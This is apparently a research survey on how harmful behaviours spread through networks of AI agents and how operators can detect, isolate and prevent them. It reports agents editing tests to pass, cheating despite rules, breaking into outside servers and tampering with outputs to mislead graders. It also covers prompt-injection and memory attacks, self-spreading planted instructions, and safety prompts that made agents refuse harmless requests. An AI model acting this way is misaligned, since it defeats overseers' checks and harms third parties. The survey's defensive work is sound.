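One case study shows why the trace matters. Three of the eight agents were attackers with false memories, but the scoring model gave higher scores to honest agents they had influenced, so the trace started from three honest agents. The inspector still found all three attackers, though it also flagged one innocent agent. PropGuard regenerated that agent's reply too, which did little harm, and the team reached the right answer.

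Yan and colleagues compared PropGuard with seven other defenses, using GPT-4o-mini agents. Under memory attack in random networks, the attack success rate was 46% with no defense, 12% with INFA-Guard and 8% with PropGuard. They trained PropGuard's inspector only on random networks, but it also worked on chains, trees and stars. It remained effective when they added agents or let the attack run for more rounds before PropGuard intervened.

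Rerunning the affected steps works well when agents only exchange answers to a question. It cannot recall an email or restore a file that an agent deleted on someone else's server, so the operator still needs to intervene before such actions happen.

### Checking a message before delivery

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem with *SAIGuard*, which estimates a message's effect before any agent reads it. It adds the message to the recipient's state in a simulated copy of the network. A graph neural network then estimates how the change would spread to other agents over the next rounds. The forecast is rough because SAIGuard doesn't run the agents themselves.

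SAIGuard learns only from clean conversations. One of its components learns to reconstruct the normal states of the agents and of the whole network, and it makes larger errors on unusual states. SAIGuard flags a message if the error is more than about three standard deviations above the typical error in clean runs. It blocks flagged messages from outside and has the sender rewrite a message between two agents if someone has tampered with it, so no agent has to leave the network.

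Shi and colleagues tested SAIGuard with four models and compared it with six other defenses, including G-Safeguard. Most tests used eight agents and three attacks at a time. Averaged over four kinds of attack and four layouts, the attack success rate was 35% with no defense, 17% with the best of the other defenses and 5% with SAIGuard. The corresponding shares of tasks completed correctly were 64%, 80% and 90%. For prompt injection alone, SAIGuard's advantage was small, at 8.5% against 9.1%. SAIGuard also had the lowest attack success rates in networks of 20, 50 and 80 agents.

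In memory attacks, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the harmful messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were harmful. In effect, the first sign of trouble then comes before the first exposure, which brings θ close to zero. But this only works for behavior that makes a message look unusual. On a coding team, a note explaining how to pass a test may look much like any other helpful note.

### How far the published results can be trusted

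The four systems can be roughly compared on tool attacks, because every team tested these attacks on GPT-4o-mini agents. The table gives attack success rates after three rounds in random networks, except that Shi and colleagues' figures are averages over four layouts and count tasks instead of agents.

| Experiments by | No defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
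| Wang and colleagues | 26.2% | 3.3% | | | |
| Zhou and colleagues | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% | | |
| Yan and colleagues | 48.3% | 25.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% | |
| Shi and colleagues | 54.1% | 18.1% | | | 9.6% |

Each system did best in its developers' own experiments. INFA-Guard left 2% of agents affected in its developers' test, but 18% when Yan and colleagues followed the same protocol. Any of these systems will therefore probably do worse on a new network than its developers reported. Nobody has tested PropGuard and SAIGuard side by side, so the table doesn't show which is better.

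None of the four teams tested its defense against attackers that know how it works and change their behavior to evade it. Their attackers usually pushed a wrong answer or a harmful instruction in every round, which gave the detectors plenty to learn from. An agent that behaves normally for hours and mentions a shortcut once would be harder to spot.

An accidental outbreak may have no attacker. The agent that discovers a shortcut is an ordinary member of the team, and its advice works. Detectors trained to recognize persuasive wrong answers have not been tested on such advice, so an operator would need to collect examples from its own network before relying on these detectors.

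### When most isolated agents are clean

In most of these experiments, a large share of the agents were attackers, often three in eight. Affected agents may be much rarer in a real network, which causes the same problem as rare harmful messages do in a quarantine. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are affected, and a detector flags 95% of affected agents and 5% of clean ones. On average, it flags 9.5 affected agents and 49.5 clean ones, so about 84% of the agents the operator isolates are clean.

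SAIGuard's figures for messages would change in the same way. If three in eight of the tested messages were harmful, its results imply a false-alarm rate of about 1%. At that rate, if only one message in a hundred were harmful, about half of the messages it flagged would be harmless.

The table compares ways to reduce false alarms. The last column uses the earlier bug-fixing example, with R at 1.5 and 60% of exposures coming before the first sign.

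| Method | Affected agents isolated | Clean agents isolated | Share of isolated agents that are clean | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check of all 1,000 agents | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% | 0.93 |
| Stricter threshold: 80% detection, 1% false alarms | 8.0 | 9.9 | 55% | 1.02 |
| Two independent checks | 9.0 | 2.5 | 22% | 0.96 |
| One check of the 100 agents that opened the contaminated note | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% | 0.93 |

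The stricter threshold isolates far fewer clean agents, but it misses enough affected ones to let the outbreak grow. In this example, the operator has to catch at least 84% of affected agents to keep R below 1. If only 20% of exposures came before the first sign, the stricter threshold would lower R to 0.54 and would be the better choice. The right threshold therefore depends on θ as well as on how much harm a false alarm does.

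Checking only the agents that opened the note detects as many affected agents as checking every agent, provided that all the affected agents opened it. It misses any agent that discovered the shortcut independently, so the operator should still check the rest occasionally.

A second check takes time, during which an affected agent could expose others. The operator can avoid this by isolating every suspect temporarily and releasing those that pass. If the second check takes ten minutes, the 49.5 clean agents lose about 8 hours of work in total, compared with about 248 hours if they stayed isolated for five hours.

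The two checks also have to use different evidence. Two copies of one model that read the same messages will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check will remove few false alarms. In the bug-fixing example, comparing the protected tests with the originals would settle whether an agent passed them honestly, but it would not catch an agent that has only recommended the shortcut.

Frequent checks can isolate many clean agents by mistake. If a detector examines each agent every hour and its mistakes are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per check means that 71% of clean agents are isolated at least once a day. In practice, some agents, such as those that maintain the tests, are probably flagged repeatedly because their work resembles the harmful behavior. The operator can give these agents a separate threshold based on their own normal activity.

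### Removing, replacing or cleaning an agent

Once the operator has confirmed that an agent is affected, the simplest response is to remove it. This does little harm if many agents do the same work, but it can stop a project if no other agent could fill the role. If ten clean agents each have a unique and necessary role and the false-alarm rate is 5%, checking each of them once has about a 40% chance of isolating at least one.

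Yan and colleagues tested the effect of cutting links by replacing PropGuard's repairs with link removal and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. For tool attacks, the share of tasks on which most agents resisted the attack fell from 97% to 87%. For memory attacks, the share with a correct majority answer fell from 93% to 85%. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of cutting links than SAIGuard's higher task scores, because SAIGuard differs from the other defenses in both how it detects harm and how it responds.

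Removing agents on weak evidence can be worse than doing nothing. Zhou and colleagues tested a defense called AgentXposed, which questions suspicious agents and then either expels them or tries to guide them back to the task. On math problems with GPT-4o-mini agents, the agents' majority answer was right 82% of the time with no defense, 75% with guidance and 65% with expulsion. On common-sense questions, both versions helped, expulsion slightly more. The difference between the two tasks may depend on how often the defense expelled agents with the right answer.

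Replacement keeps the agent's place in the network, but the new agent has to be able to do the same job. INFA-Guard replaces an affected agent with a full copy of a trusted one, including its role, memory and tools. This works when all the agents are answering the same question. But if the affected agent was the only one allowed to merge code, replacing it with a copy of a tester would leave the team with no agent allowed to merge code. An operator can prepare by keeping a standby for each unique role, with the same instructions and tools but an empty memory.

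A replacement may also rediscover the shortcut if it inherits the task that led the first agent to cheat. If an agent cannot fix the bug without changing the test, the operator should correct the task before reassigning it.

Cleaning an agent preserves what it has learned about its work, which matters most for long projects. It is also the riskiest option, because the operator may miss a copy of the technique in the agent's files. As a compromise, the operator can start a new session with the same role and give it only the notes a reviewer has approved.

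### Readmitting an agent

After cleaning the agent and the shared files it reads, the operator can check whether the behavior is gone by giving the agent a practice task similar to the one on which it cheated. Even if the agent passes, the operator can let it read before letting it write, because it cannot spread the behavior to other agents without outgoing links. G-Safeguard creates the same arrangement by cutting only the outgoing links. The operator can restore these links once the agent has worked without trouble for longer than affected agents usually take to show signs of the behavior.

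How cautiously to readmit agents depends on the operator's goal. Thompson and colleagues distinguish three meanings of controlling an outbreak: ending transmission in an area, keeping R below 1, and keeping the number of severe cases manageable. If the behavior is a shortcut that a later code review would catch, keeping R below 1 may be enough, and the operator can readmit agents quickly. If the agents have been attacking another company's servers, a single relapse could do serious damage, so it is safer to end their sessions and start new ones.

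## Making each agent less likely to adopt or pass on a behavior

Isolating an agent does not change how it will respond to the next contaminated note. An operator can also lower q, the chance that an exposed agent adopts the behavior, through agent-level filtering, which uses measures inside or around each agent. Filtering can act at three points. For example, when a bug-fixing agent reads a note about editing tests, filtering can stop it from accepting the note as advice to follow, from editing a test, or from telling other agents.

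Stopping a behavior at one of these points may not stop it at the next. If software prevents an agent from editing tests, the agent may still recommend the shortcut to a teammate that has no such restriction. Conversely, an agent that edits a test and tells no one does damage without spreading the behavior to other agents.

| Measure | How it works | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The system prompt, the standing instructions an agent reads at the start of a session, describes the danger and tells the agent to refuse | Mostly on what the agent accepts |
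| Training on refusals | The developer trains the model on examples of turning down or correcting harmful work | On all three points |
| Source labels | The software marks each text as coming from a user, a tool or another agent | On what the agent accepts |
| Action review | A second model checks a risky action before it runs | On what the agent does |

Source labels are the simplest of these. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes labels that help an agent tell a user's input from another agent's text. A label helps only if the model gives less weight to some sources than to others. Developers try to achieve this with instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to rank its operator's instructions above untrusted content. But *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that models still favor instructions that come late in their context, especially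 ones that read like a direct request from a user. A teammate's message usually comes late. In the chain experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, where agents met in pairs and kept only their files afterward, the planted material spread even though the software marked every message with its sender's name.

### How many agents need protection

Suppose an operator protects a share g of the agents, and the protection blocks a share e of the adoptions that would otherwise happen. In a well-mixed network, where every agent is equally likely to meet every other, a share g of all exposures reach protected agents. Those agents adopt with probability q(1 − e) and the rest with probability q, so the average is

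(1 − g)q + g(1 − e)q = q(1 − ge).

R shrinks by the same factor, to R(1 − ge). This is below 1 if

g > (1 − 1/R)/e.

With R = 2 and a measure that blocks 90% of adoptions, the operator has to protect more than 0.5/0.9 of the agents, or about 56%. If the measure blocks only 40%, the required share is 125%, so this measure alone cannot stop the spread, since protecting every agent would still leave R at 1.2.

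| R without protection | Share to protect if e = 0.9 | If e = 0.6 | If e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 19% | 28% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 56% | 83% |
| 2 | 56% | 83% | Impossible |
| 4 | 83% | Impossible | Impossible |

Weak measures can together stop the spread if they act at different points. Suppose the 40% measure reduces adoption, and a second measure makes protected agents that do adopt the behavior expose 40% fewer others. Together they prevent 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%, of the conversions that would pass through a protected agent. If R = 2, protecting just over 78% of the agents is enough to bring it below 1.

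The formula fails if protected agents are grouped together. By the formula, protecting 60% of the agents with e = 0.9 lowers R from 2 to 0.92. But if the unprotected agents work in their own teams and 80% of their contacts are with one another, each still converts 1.6 others in those teams, so the outbreak grows there. An operator who cannot protect every agent should spread the protection across teams or start with the hubs.

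Repeated exposure also makes protection less effective. If a warning lowers q from 0.10 to 0.01, it blocks 90% of adoptions at a single exposure. If exposures are independent, an agent that encounters the shortcut 20 times has an 18% chance of adopting it with the warning and an 88% chance without it, a reduction of only 79%. A warning therefore works better alongside a quarantine that keeps agents from seeing the same note repeatedly.

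### A warning about ideas that spread themselves

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a warning in their chain experiment. They added one paragraph to the file that defines an agent's character and is loaded into its system prompt. In it, they told the agent that some agents had picked up patterns of thought or goals that try to spread, and asked it to recognize, resist and help stop them. They also told it to refuse any request that it was asked to both carry out and pass on to the next agent.

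The warning stopped all four planted instructions the researchers tested, which ranged from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. That puts e close to 1, so at R = 2 an operator would need to warn only slightly more than half of the agents. The researchers had a model write the warning in one attempt and did not refine it. Some warned agents also persuaded affected agents to clean their files, so the warning may reduce R more than the formula implies.

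The researchers then tried to evolve material that could overcome the warning. They ran their selection process for 15 generations against warned agents and tested more than 150 versions. The model that rewrote the material could read the full conversations, including the warning. No version got past the first hop. Most failed to persuade even the first agent, and in a few cases an agent carried out the action but refused to pass the request on.

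One reason to expect this is that, in these experiments, material spread over many hops only if it plainly told agents to pass it on, which is the feature the warning describes. A version that hides the request is harder to recognize, but agents are also less likely to repeat it. One of the bred versions used subtler language about spreading and converted the first agent about 5% of the time.

The test used only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and one way of generating material, which tends to produce open appeals. Papadopoulos and colleagues say they cannot rule out that more sophisticated material would succeed, for example by persuading an agent to ignore its system prompt altogether. They also kept meetings short, so they did not test whether a warning still works after an agent has read hundreds of pages of other text.

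*AgentWorm* gives a more pessimistic assessment of such instructions. It calls them a useful extra layer but "neither sufficient nor reliable" alone, because they operate within the same reasoning that the attack exploits. If the harmful text is already in an agent's configuration file, the agent treats it as its own instructions and gives it as much authority as the warning. The operator should therefore put the warning where the agent cannot edit it.

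Making the whole configuration file read-only may also help, since agents in the chain experiment spread the material much less when they had saved it in other files. Each of those agents would need about six meetings, instead of two, for the material to keep spreading. This difference may overstate the benefit, because agents that chose to save the material elsewhere may already have been less willing to spread it.

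### Tasks, identities and settings

In the same experiments, agents with a coding task spread the material less than idle agents did, mostly because unfinished work distracted those that had already taken it in. A task therefore lowers c more than q. The agent is still affected and may start spreading the material again if it runs out of work.

Giving agents an identity protected them only in some cases. Agents whose character file said only that their character was not yet defined were easier to convert than agents with the default file from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. The default file includes guidance about handling users' data carefully, and agents were often reluctant to overwrite it. Two harmful ideologies that had spread in the coding team failed to convert any agent that had this file. But a vivid personality did not stop an agent playing a pirate from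 following planted instructions. It installed the software they specified and copied the instructions into its own file, and it stayed in character throughout. An operator should probably fill the file with principles for handling requests rather than rely on a colorful character.

Telling agents that they were meeting on a social network for agents made them considerably more suspicious. One target replied that it could not verify who was writing and that a request to pass something along a chain was a red flag. The messages still came from one other agent, so the description of the setting alone changed how the target treated them. Operators could tell their agents that a shared board is a public place where anyone may have written anything, but this would probably make the agents more skeptical of good advice too.

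### Shortcuts that agents know are forbidden

All of these results concern material that includes a request to spread it. The line about a working shortcut in the bug-fixing team's notes includes no such request. It only explains how an agent passed a test, so agents warned about self-spreading ideas have no reason to object to it.

A rule against the shortcut may not be enough either. In every condition of Vaid's experiments, the instructions ended with a rule against changing or bypassing tests, writing code that singles out the test's inputs, or altering the scoring. Each problem had one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so an honest solution always failed it. Most agents that had seen a cheat accepted still cheated on the next problem. In Google DeepMind's work, a rule against cheating also failed to stop the method from spreading.

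The difference may be that the warning helps an agent identify something it might otherwise mistake for a harmless request, whereas a rule about tests repeats what the agent can already see. An agent that sees a teammate's cheat accepted may also conclude that no one enforces the rule. For shortcuts, an operator could try warning agents that a teammate's success does not make a method allowed, and that they should report any task they cannot solve honestly. The near-perfect results for self-spreading ideas do not show how well this warning would work, so the operator should measure q with and without it.

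### Training agents to refuse

A habit trained into a model is present in every agent that runs on it, even when an operator forgets to include a warning. In the chain experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved as if it had already read the warning. Even the first agent, which had the harmful instructions in its configuration file, refused to follow them, deleted them and warned the agent it met. The researchers could not breed material that spread among Sonnet agents, even when the requested action was harmless. They suggest that the stronger Claude models have learned to treat self-spreading ideas as harmful in themselves.

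Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its character file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to convert as Claude Haiku 4.5, so general ability evidently can't replace learning this particular refusal.

Wu and colleagues tested agents on a benchmark in which they take over harmful work already under way. The results suggest that training on direct requests alone is not enough. Wu and colleagues argue that developers should train agents to reject and correct such work, but they do not test this training.

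Training can also make agents more likely to adopt harmful behavior. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward for the match. In one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack, agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. If a developer adds examples of refusal but still rewards break-ins, the model may learn whichever behavior earns more reward.

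### Production instructions and a second model

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July lacked protections that OpenAI gives its customers' agents, because the test they were taking, a hacking test called ExploitGym, was meant to measure their full abilities. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to see how much those protections matter. It measures how readily a model working on ExploitGym breaks into systems outside its task. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) instead of the short, generic prompts used for research models.

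If the effect holds up, it is very large for a measure that needs no retraining. In the earlier example, a behavior with a 1 in 100,000 chance per decision had a 63% chance of starting somewhere within 100,000 decisions, or one day's work for a thousand agents. Making the behavior 100 times less likely per decision lowers that daily chance to about 1%. The same agents would then have to work for about a hundred days before the chance of it starting reached 63%.

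But the result is preliminary, and OpenAI measured it only after the incident, when it knew what behavior to look for. Its technical report says "can drop", gives no number of runs, and refers to the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another. It does not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harness, or say how the agents responded to a board where hundreds of others were already cooperating. The figure therefore describes only how often agents start or carry out the behavior in this evaluation.

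OpenAI also tested a second model as a reviewer, using records of the incident. In OpenAI's coding product Codex, this reviewer checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run, and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. If it had been running during the incident, it would have changed what happened next, because a blocked agent tries something else and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up.

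An operator should pause the session after a serious flag, not just block the flagged action. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions and an agent makes five attempts. If the agent can try again after each block, there is a 67% chance that at least one attempt gets through. If the first flag pauses the session, the chance is 20%.

The reviewer also needs a record that the agent cannot change. In training, OpenAI's models sometimes tried to mislead automated graders by tampering with their own outputs or message logs, although none of the observed attempts altered the logs that graders or monitors saw. A reviewer that checks only actions with elevated permissions will miss an ordinary note to a teammate, because sending one may not require those permissions. It must also check outgoing messages to cover the third point.

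### The cost to cooperation

An agent warned about self-spreading ideas may refuse useful requests along with harmful ones. For example, "Apply this security fix and tell the other teams to do the same" is good advice, but it exactly fits the warning's description of a self-spreading idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues report how far the planted material spread, but they don't report how often warned agents refused useful requests like this one.

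Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different roles, including a project manager. After work began, they sent one agent a message designed to make the laboratory carry out a dangerous reaction. That agent could not easily do so alone, so the instruction usually had to reach the agent in charge of the robot. They counted a run as a failure if any agent ordered the reaction.

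The researchers compared a safety instruction in the system prompt with what they call a vaccine, a false memory in which the agent had received a harmful request and handled it safely. The memory described an unrelated scenario, such as being asked to send the laboratory's microscope to an outside address. Each protection had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also acts to stop the spread.

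To measure the downside, the researchers gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many the agents accepted. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models.

| Protection | Runs without the dangerous reaction | Harmless unusual requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instruction | 87% | 52% |
| Active instruction | 88% | 61% |
| Passive memory | 83% | 88% |
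| Active memory | 90% | 88% |

The four protections differed little in safety, given 180 runs for each, but they differed much more in how far they reduced acceptance of harmless requests. With one version of GPT-4o, both safety instructions prevented every dangerous reaction, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% with the passive instruction and 17% with the active one. The passive memory also prevented every dangerous reaction in that model, and acceptance stayed at 92%.

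An example may work better than a general instruction to beware of suspicious messages because it shows the agent what a harmful request looks like. But the results varied by model. A passive memory did not help GPT-4o mini, which succeeded in half of its runs with or without it, while an active memory raised its success rate to 86%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the safety instructions seemed to make things worse.

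Active protection could stop an outbreak even after the first agent was converted. In one run, the first target accepted the harmful message and passed it on, but the agents that received it refused and alerted the rest. Protection also reduced the number of messages from compromised agents by up to 2.8 per run for one model.

These percentages do not measure e, because a run can fail after one conversion or succeed after several. Peigné and colleagues also used models from 2024 or earlier, simple attacks and a single setting. Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of teamwork, since a careful agent might be right to question some of them. Still, the comparison gives operators a reason to test each protection on harmless as well as harmful requests, and to try an example before a general instruction.

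A fixed example may not resemble the next attack. In *AgentAntibody*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a defense that learns from an agent's encounters what its user would and would not accept. Across three benchmarks and four models, it prevented harmful actions better than existing defenses while preserving legitimate work, even when the harmful action was compatible with the stated task. Many shortcuts are compatible with the task in this way. For example, an agent asked to make a test pass can do so by editing the test. The benchmarks concern instructions hidden in what an agent reads, so they don't show how well the method would resist harmful suggestions from a teammate that is trying to help.

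### What reminders and warnings do for people

Researchers have tried similar measures on people who share false news. An accuracy prompt reminds people to think about whether something is true, for instance by asking them to rate one unrelated headline before they decide what to share. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 of their group's experiments with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompts lowered people's intention to share false headlines from 0.341 to 0.309, about 10%. They did not significantly affect people's intention to share true headlines.

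For slowing spread, the relevant figure is the 10% reduction in sharing of false headlines. The gap between intentions to share true and false headlines grew by 72%, but it was small to begin with. By the coverage formula, prompting everyone would stop a false story only if its R were below 1.11. Combinations of prompts reduced sharing of false headlines by 16.5%, which raises that limit to 1.20.

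The effect has proved real, but its size has varied between studies. The original experiment, *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, found that a prompt nearly tripled people's ability to favor true COVID-19 headlines over false ones when sharing. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) repeated the experiment with 701 people and found no effect, then found a small one after adding 882 more. Pennycook and Rand found that the effect did not fade significantly as participants worked through a series of headlines, but this is little evidence that it lasts into the following week. They also cite a 2021 field experiment in which prompts improved what Twitter users shared.

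Prebunking is closer to the warning for agents. It prepares people for manipulation before they encounter it, usually through what psychologists call inoculation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement, describes inoculation as a warning that someone may try to mislead you, together with an explanation of why the claim or technique is wrong. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and emotional language. In six randomized studies with 6,464 people and a field study on YouTube with 22,632, the videos helped people recognize manipulation. They also improved people's decisions about what to share.

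Recognizing a manipulation technique does not always change behavior. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, gave 2,430 people a simulated social network and found that inoculation reduced engagement with misinformation more than labeling posts as false did. But Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) emphasize the limits of inoculation in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, pointing out that people who spot a technique when asked about it may not notice it while scrolling.

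The largest test on a live network was inconclusive. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) targeted 967,640 Twitter accounts with advertisements containing either an inoculation video or a control video, and found no meaningful change in what people posted. In the first of its two studies, links to unreliable sites made up about 0.47% of posts with links in both groups. But only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw a video. Even if the inoculation video had cut unreliable links by 10% among its viewers, the whole group's rate would have fallen by less than 1%, a change that random variation could easily hide.

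How long inoculation lasts seems to depend on what it teaches. The 2025 paper cites earlier work in which the effect of that video faded within 48 hours. But the review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes an inoculation against false claims about climate change that still gave full protection after a week.

### Why models and people may respond differently

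The warning for agents worked far better than any of these measures for people, partly because an operator can put it in every agent's system prompt. It then stays in the agent's context for the whole session, whereas a person watches a video once. Developers also train models to follow the system prompt, while people have no obligation to follow an advertisement. A warning to agents probably weakens more with the amount of text that follows it than with time. If so, repeating it just before an agent reads a shared board may help.

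The studies also measured different things. Much of the planted material openly asked agents to copy it, so it was easier to recognize than a misleading headline. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* distinguishes people who forget to consider accuracy from those who share falsehoods knowingly. A reminder should help only the first group. The agents that cheated on tests after reading a rule against it look more like the second. OpenAI likewise found that its models were very explicit in their reasoning when they planned to deceive the graders. For such agents, a better reminder may help less than giving them an honest way to finish the task or adding a reviewer that can stop them.

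Copies of one model with the same instructions also tend to respond more alike than people do, so a misleading message that fools one copy is likely to fool the others. A warning that blocks 95% of adoptions today may block almost none once a new wording gets past it, and the failure will appear across the whole network at the same time. An operator can prepare by testing the warning against each new version of a behavior that appears in the logs, and by giving some agents a different model or a differently worded warning.

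## Combining the measures, counting their costs and testing them

Most of the measures so far are too weak to stop a fast-spreading behavior alone. Suppose R is 1.8, and an operator has one measure that reduces exposures by 30% and another that reduces adoption by 30%. Either one alone lowers R to 1.26, so outbreaks can still grow. Together they give

R = 1.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.88,

and the average outbreak, 1/(1 − R), reaches about 8 agents. A third measure of the same strength would lower R to 0.62 and the average outbreak to 2.6 agents.

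### When measures fail together

This multiplication assumes that a harmful note that gets past the first measure is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Suppose the first measure is a filter that removes 30% of harmful messages, and the second is a warning that prevents 30% of adoptions. A calm, technical note may get past both. If φ is the correlation between their failures, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together), the share of exposures that get past both is

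0.49 + 0.21φ.

R is back at 1 when φ is about 0.31. When φ is 1, the second measure adds nothing and R is 1.26.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which would put R at 1.03 in the example. The number of independent votes among k judges is roughly

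k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

or 2.2 for these nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Adding more judges of this kind could never provide more than about 2.6 independent votes.

Using models from different companies only partly protects against shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

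These studies tested answers to questions, so they don't measure the correlation between a filter's misses and a warning's failures, but they do give operators a reason not to assume the two are independent. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch. An operator can go further by combining different kinds of measures, such as a filter and a limit on how many agents read an unreviewed note, because the limit works however persuasive the note is.

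Different measures can also fail on the same base model. Suppose half the agents run model A and half run model B, in evenly mixed teams. One instruction tells agents not to pass on unreviewed methods, and another tells them not to adopt such methods. Each instruction has a 60% effect on one model and none on the other, so its average effect is 30%.

| Where the instructions work | R |
|---|---|
| One works on model A, the other on model B | 0.72 |
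| Success is unrelated to the model | 0.88 |
| Both work only on model B | 1.04 |

The last case is worse if developers group agents by model, because R stays at 1.8 in the teams that run model A. The same problem arises when a technique has several versions. If one wording gets past both measures every time, its R is still 1.8, and it will soon replace the wordings that the measures catch. An operator should therefore calculate R for the version and the model that the measures handle worst.

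### A simulation of combined measures on Twitter

The best-known study of combined measures is about people rather than AI agents. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, collected 1.04 billion Twitter posts about the 2020 US election and identified 430 misleading stories in them. They fitted a model to 454 bursts of activity totaling about 10.5 million posts.

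The model works in five-minute steps. Each story has a virality, v, which represents its current visibility. New posts raise v according to how many followers their authors have, and v fades with time. The expected number of posts in the next step is e^(α + βv), where α and β are constants that the researchers estimated separately for each burst. They then reran the bursts with different measures in place.

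| Simulated measure | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|
| Remove all posts on every story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove all posts on every story after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Lower every story's virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Prompt all users to share 10% less | 26.4% |
| Ban verified accounts that spread three misleading stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
| Stronger combination | 63.0% |

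After two hours, the modest combination lowered virality by 10% for only 5% of stories, and after four hours it removed a fifth of those stories. It also included the 10% prompt, a three-strikes rule for verified accounts and those with over 100,000 followers, and the removal of the 1,504 accounts that Twitter had already taken down by early 2021. The effect of those removals alone is unclear because the paper reports it as 30% but gives an 89% interval of 10.2% to 22.7%, so one of these figures must be wrong.

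Multiplying the separate effects of the prompt and the bans predicts a reduction of roughly 40–55%, which is about what the combination achieved. Slowing and removing stories contributed little because these measures reached so few of them. Fast removal was the strongest measure in the table, but only when it covered everything.

The result depends on several assumptions. Because v is in an exponent, a 10% cut in virality can reduce posts by much more than 10%. If βv is 5, the cut removes 39% of the posts expected in the next step. An operator should therefore not expect a 10% limit on messages to produce a 45% reduction. The model also assumes that one exposure is enough for someone to share a story, and it does not represent who follows whom.

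The simulated users don't adapt, either. They never reword a story that Twitter has removed, and banned users don't return under new names or take the story elsewhere. This assumption is the least safe one to apply to AI agents, which have both reworded techniques and built new channels. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked that their model reproduced the observed number of posts, but testing the predicted effects of the measures would have required an experiment by Twitter.

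### What the combination costs

The losses of useful messages multiply as well. If each of four measures lets 90% of useful messages through, about 66% get through all four. In the opening example, the third measure spares about six agents per outbreak. A fourth would spare less than one and block the same share of the remaining useful messages as the third. An operator should stop adding measures once R is far enough below 1 to allow for errors in the estimate.

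Combining independent monitors can raise more false alarms. Two monitors that each flag 5% of clean agents will together flag almost 10% if their mistakes are unrelated, compared with 5% if they make the same ones. Measures can also make their targets too suspicious. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) warn that fact-checks and media literacy tips can reduce trust in accurate information too, based on a study of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Safety instructions similarly made agents in the simulated chemistry laboratory refuse harmless requests more often.

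Combining the measures also concentrates power. Whoever runs the filter, the review of shared boards and the isolation of agents decides what the whole network may read. If that reviewer is an agent, it is a new hub, and once affected it could approve harmful notes and hold back warnings about them. An operator can reduce this danger by splitting the powers to hold items, delete them and hear appeals among different reviewers, and by recording every decision in a log that no agent can alter.

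### Warnings that changed nothing

Google DeepMind's run shows how easily warnings in a network of agents can go unused. The 24 whistleblowers relied on the same library, board and private messages through which the cheat spread. One audited the library and told three peers that the proofs were false. Another confirmed the flaw in a local test, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. According to The Next Web, the agents believed that their complaints went straight to the organizers, but nobody read them until the run was over. Clark reports that the agents also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalize whoever had submitted it. Some honest agents stopped working in protest, which left more of the problems to the cheaters.

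Vaid's experiments suggest another reason for the failure. In teams where the shared record showed a cheat without showing whether the system had accepted it, 54 of 84 agents cheated. An honest warning in the team chat lowered this to 18. In a direct comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did after the same warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted. DeepMind's grader had accepted every false proof before other agents could see it, so the whistleblowers' warnings always came too late.

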